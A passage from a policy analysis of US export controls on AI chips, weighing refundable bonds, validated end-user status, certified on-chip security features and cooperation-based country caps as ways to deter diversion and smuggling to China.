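A bond is much more practical when the burden of proof is on the buyer. If BIS had to discover and prove each diversion, and succeeded one time in four, the bond on a $30,000 chip would have to exceed $80,000 to deter diversion. If the buyer instead had to prove every year that it still had the chip, the chance of forfeiture might be 90 percent, and a bond of $22,500 would be enough.

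Even the smaller bond would be a burden. A company buying 5,000 chips would pay $150 million for them and deposit another $112.5 million. If it borrowed the deposit at 8 percent, it would pay $9 million a year in interest. An insurer could instead guarantee the bond for a premium, as insurers do for American importers' customs bonds. The insurer would investigate buyers carefully because its own money would be at risk, but it might refuse a new company or a small university with little credit history. BIS could reduce the cost by returning part of the bond each year as the chips lost value.

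Smugglers might pass the cost of the deposit on to their customers. A Chinese laboratory that badly needed chips could pay it as part of the price, perhaps with help from its government. A cap would limit how many chips the laboratory could get this way. Buyers could also claim that chips had been lost to fire or theft, so they would have to bear such losses themselves or insure against them.

No government appears to require a bond of this kind for AI chips. ZTE's $400 million escrow worked on the same principle, but BIS demanded it only after the company had broken the rules. The nearest arrangement for chips is a 2025 deal under which Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain sales to China (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). That payment works like a tax, because the companies owe it wherever the chips end up. Former officials questioned whether the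 deal was legal, since the Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from charging fees for license applications. A refundable deposit is not quite a fee, but BIS would have clearer legal authority to require one if Congress authorized it.

### Losing validated status

A buyer can also lose a privilege, such as validated end-user status. BIS created this status in 2007, and a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments decides who has it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) extended the program to data centers in October 2024. A data center first had to meet strict physical and cybersecurity requirements, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Exporters could then supply it without a separate license for each order.

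A status that lets large, careful buyers exceed a cap also gives them a reason to stay careful. If a company plans to keep expanding, losing the status could hurt it more than a fine. BIS also does not have to collect anything, so it does not matter how much money the company has or where it keeps it. The threat is weaker against a company that has finished building and does not need more chips.

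The clearest examples of removal have had little to do with diversion. In 2025 BIS withdrew the status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, and of a factory in Dalian that SK Hynix had acquired from Intel. TSMC lost a similar waiver. The companies had used these privileges to import chipmaking equipment. BIS, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it wanted to close "export control loopholes" that put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage".

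Withdrawing the companies' export privileges was expected to add 1,000 license applications, according to MLex's *US Commerce removes certain export privileges for Intel, Samsung* (2025). That is about 3 percent of the number BIS processed in 2025. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC received annual licenses for 2026 around the time their old privileges ended, according to IBS Electronics, a distributor relaying Reuters reports. They therefore kept their supply of equipment and mainly lost the assurance that they could import it in later years.

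An earlier removal looks more like a sanction. In December 2024, BIS removed three entities from the program in the same rule that added 140 to the Entity List (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). But if companies can also lose the status for commercial reasons, they have less reason to pay for audits and security. BIS could strengthen the incentive by publishing which conduct leads to removal and how a company can regain its status.

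Validated status also gives smugglers an opportunity. Because BIS no longer reviews each order, a dishonest manager at an approved company could divert chips between audits. Smugglers might try to buy an approved company for the same reason. Most of the paperwork comes at the start, and it is easier for a large cloud provider than for a local one.

BIS ended the program for data centers in November 2026 (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The list of approved entities in the United Arab Emirates could serve a similar purpose if BIS removed companies whose chips went missing.

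### Higher limits for chips with security features

In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed making the limit depend on the chip as well as the buyer. The proposed cut in the small-order exemption, from 1,700 H100s per buyer each year to 200, would have applied only to chips without certified security features, and only in countries with a higher risk of diversion. These included India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, and those already in groups D:1 and D:4.

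BIS would have certified each model once. The designer would have had to show that the chip resisted tampering, and also that it either allowed regular location checks or became much less useful for dangerous purposes. CNAS describes two ways of achieving the second aim:

- With offline licensing, a chip needs a renewable license to operate and slows down or stops when it has used up the license.
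- With bandwidth bottlenecking, only a limited number of chips can exchange data at high speed, which makes it harder to train a large model on them.

Offline licensing would let the seller punish diversion without finding the smuggler, by refusing to renew a missing chip's license. The chip would then lose its value even in a Chinese data center, unless someone there could defeat the mechanism.

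Under Burga's draft, designers would also have had to report evidence that someone had defeated a security feature, and BIS could then have revoked the certification. If 100 companies each bought 1,700 certified chips a year, revocation would reduce their combined license-free limit from 170,000 chips to 20,000. At $25,000 per chip, the price implied by Burga's figures, the designer could lose up to $3.75 billion in license-free sales each year. Revocation would penalize a company that can pay and can repair the flaw, which fines for diversion often fail to do.

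But the designer would also have a reason to keep quiet about flaws. Revocation would hurt honest buyers of the same model and not affect chips already sold. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required license holders to report tampering, including attempts to disable or fake a security feature. Such a duty helps only if the government can punish companies that hide what they know.

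Burga argued that the plan carried little risk, because even if every security feature failed, the limit would be no higher than it already was. That was true in 2025, but BIS has since abolished the small-order exemption. The plan would relax the controls in Malaysia, where a local buyer may now need a license for a single server, so a broken security feature would matter more there. The plan would still tighten the controls in India, where most buyers need no license.

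Burga accepted that location checks were ready but opposed requiring every feature on all exported chips, because some features would need years of research. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, tracking may become standard, and BIS could then offer higher limits for more ambitious features such as offline licensing.

BIS has tried the idea only in part. In October 2023 it asked for proposals to exempt hardware that limited the training of large models, according to CNAS. The AI Diffusion Rule later made national validated status depend on showing that chips had not left the approved country, but BIS never enforced the rule. Burga's best precedent is BIS's treatment of data exports, which it has exempted from normal restrictions since 2016 if companies encrypt the data to a high standard. The major American cloud providers now advertise that they comply. Companies will evidently adopt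 a security standard in return for easier exports, although encrypting data costs much less than redesigning a chip.

### Country limits that reward cooperation

A country's limit can also depend on its government's record. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment proposed letting countries earn a place in the AI Diffusion Rule's most trusted group. It wanted to immediately admit the remaining European Union members, as well as Israel, Switzerland and Iceland. It listed action against chip smuggling among the concessions the United States could seek from India.

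A fixed country cap gives a government little reason to investigate smugglers, because the limit stays the same whatever it does. The prospect of better access would give it a reason, without harming honest buyers as punishing the country would. The Carnegie Endowment article also favored broad country groups because smugglers move between countries. After the United States tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and the article predicted that it would appear next in India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. BIS added Brazil to its list of risky countries 18 months later, which fits the prediction, although there is little public evidence of diversion through Brazil.

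The Carnegie Endowment advised against specifying which reforms would earn a country a promotion, so that the United States could keep its bargaining power. But a government that does not know which reforms are required may decide that they are not worth the political difficulty. A published test would give governments a clearer incentive to reform, but the United States would lose some bargaining power.

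A larger trusted group would also give smugglers more countries where sellers ask fewer questions. The Carnegie Endowment wanted to admit countries it considered low-risk, but smugglers might move there once the rules changed. It explained how countries could move up, but not what would get them demoted. Demoting a country would be difficult once companies had built data centers there that depended on easy access to chips.

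Common rules for each group of countries would at least save the government work. The Carnegie Endowment warned that separate deals with dozens of countries would overwhelm the government, since four departments can review a license application and any of them can vote to deny it or add conditions.

The United States has never tested a country cap that rises with cooperation. The AI Diffusion Rule's doubled allocations would have come closest, but BIS never enforced the rule. Under the November 2026 rule, a government's cooperation may help its companies get licenses, but the government cannot know in advance how many more chips they will receive.
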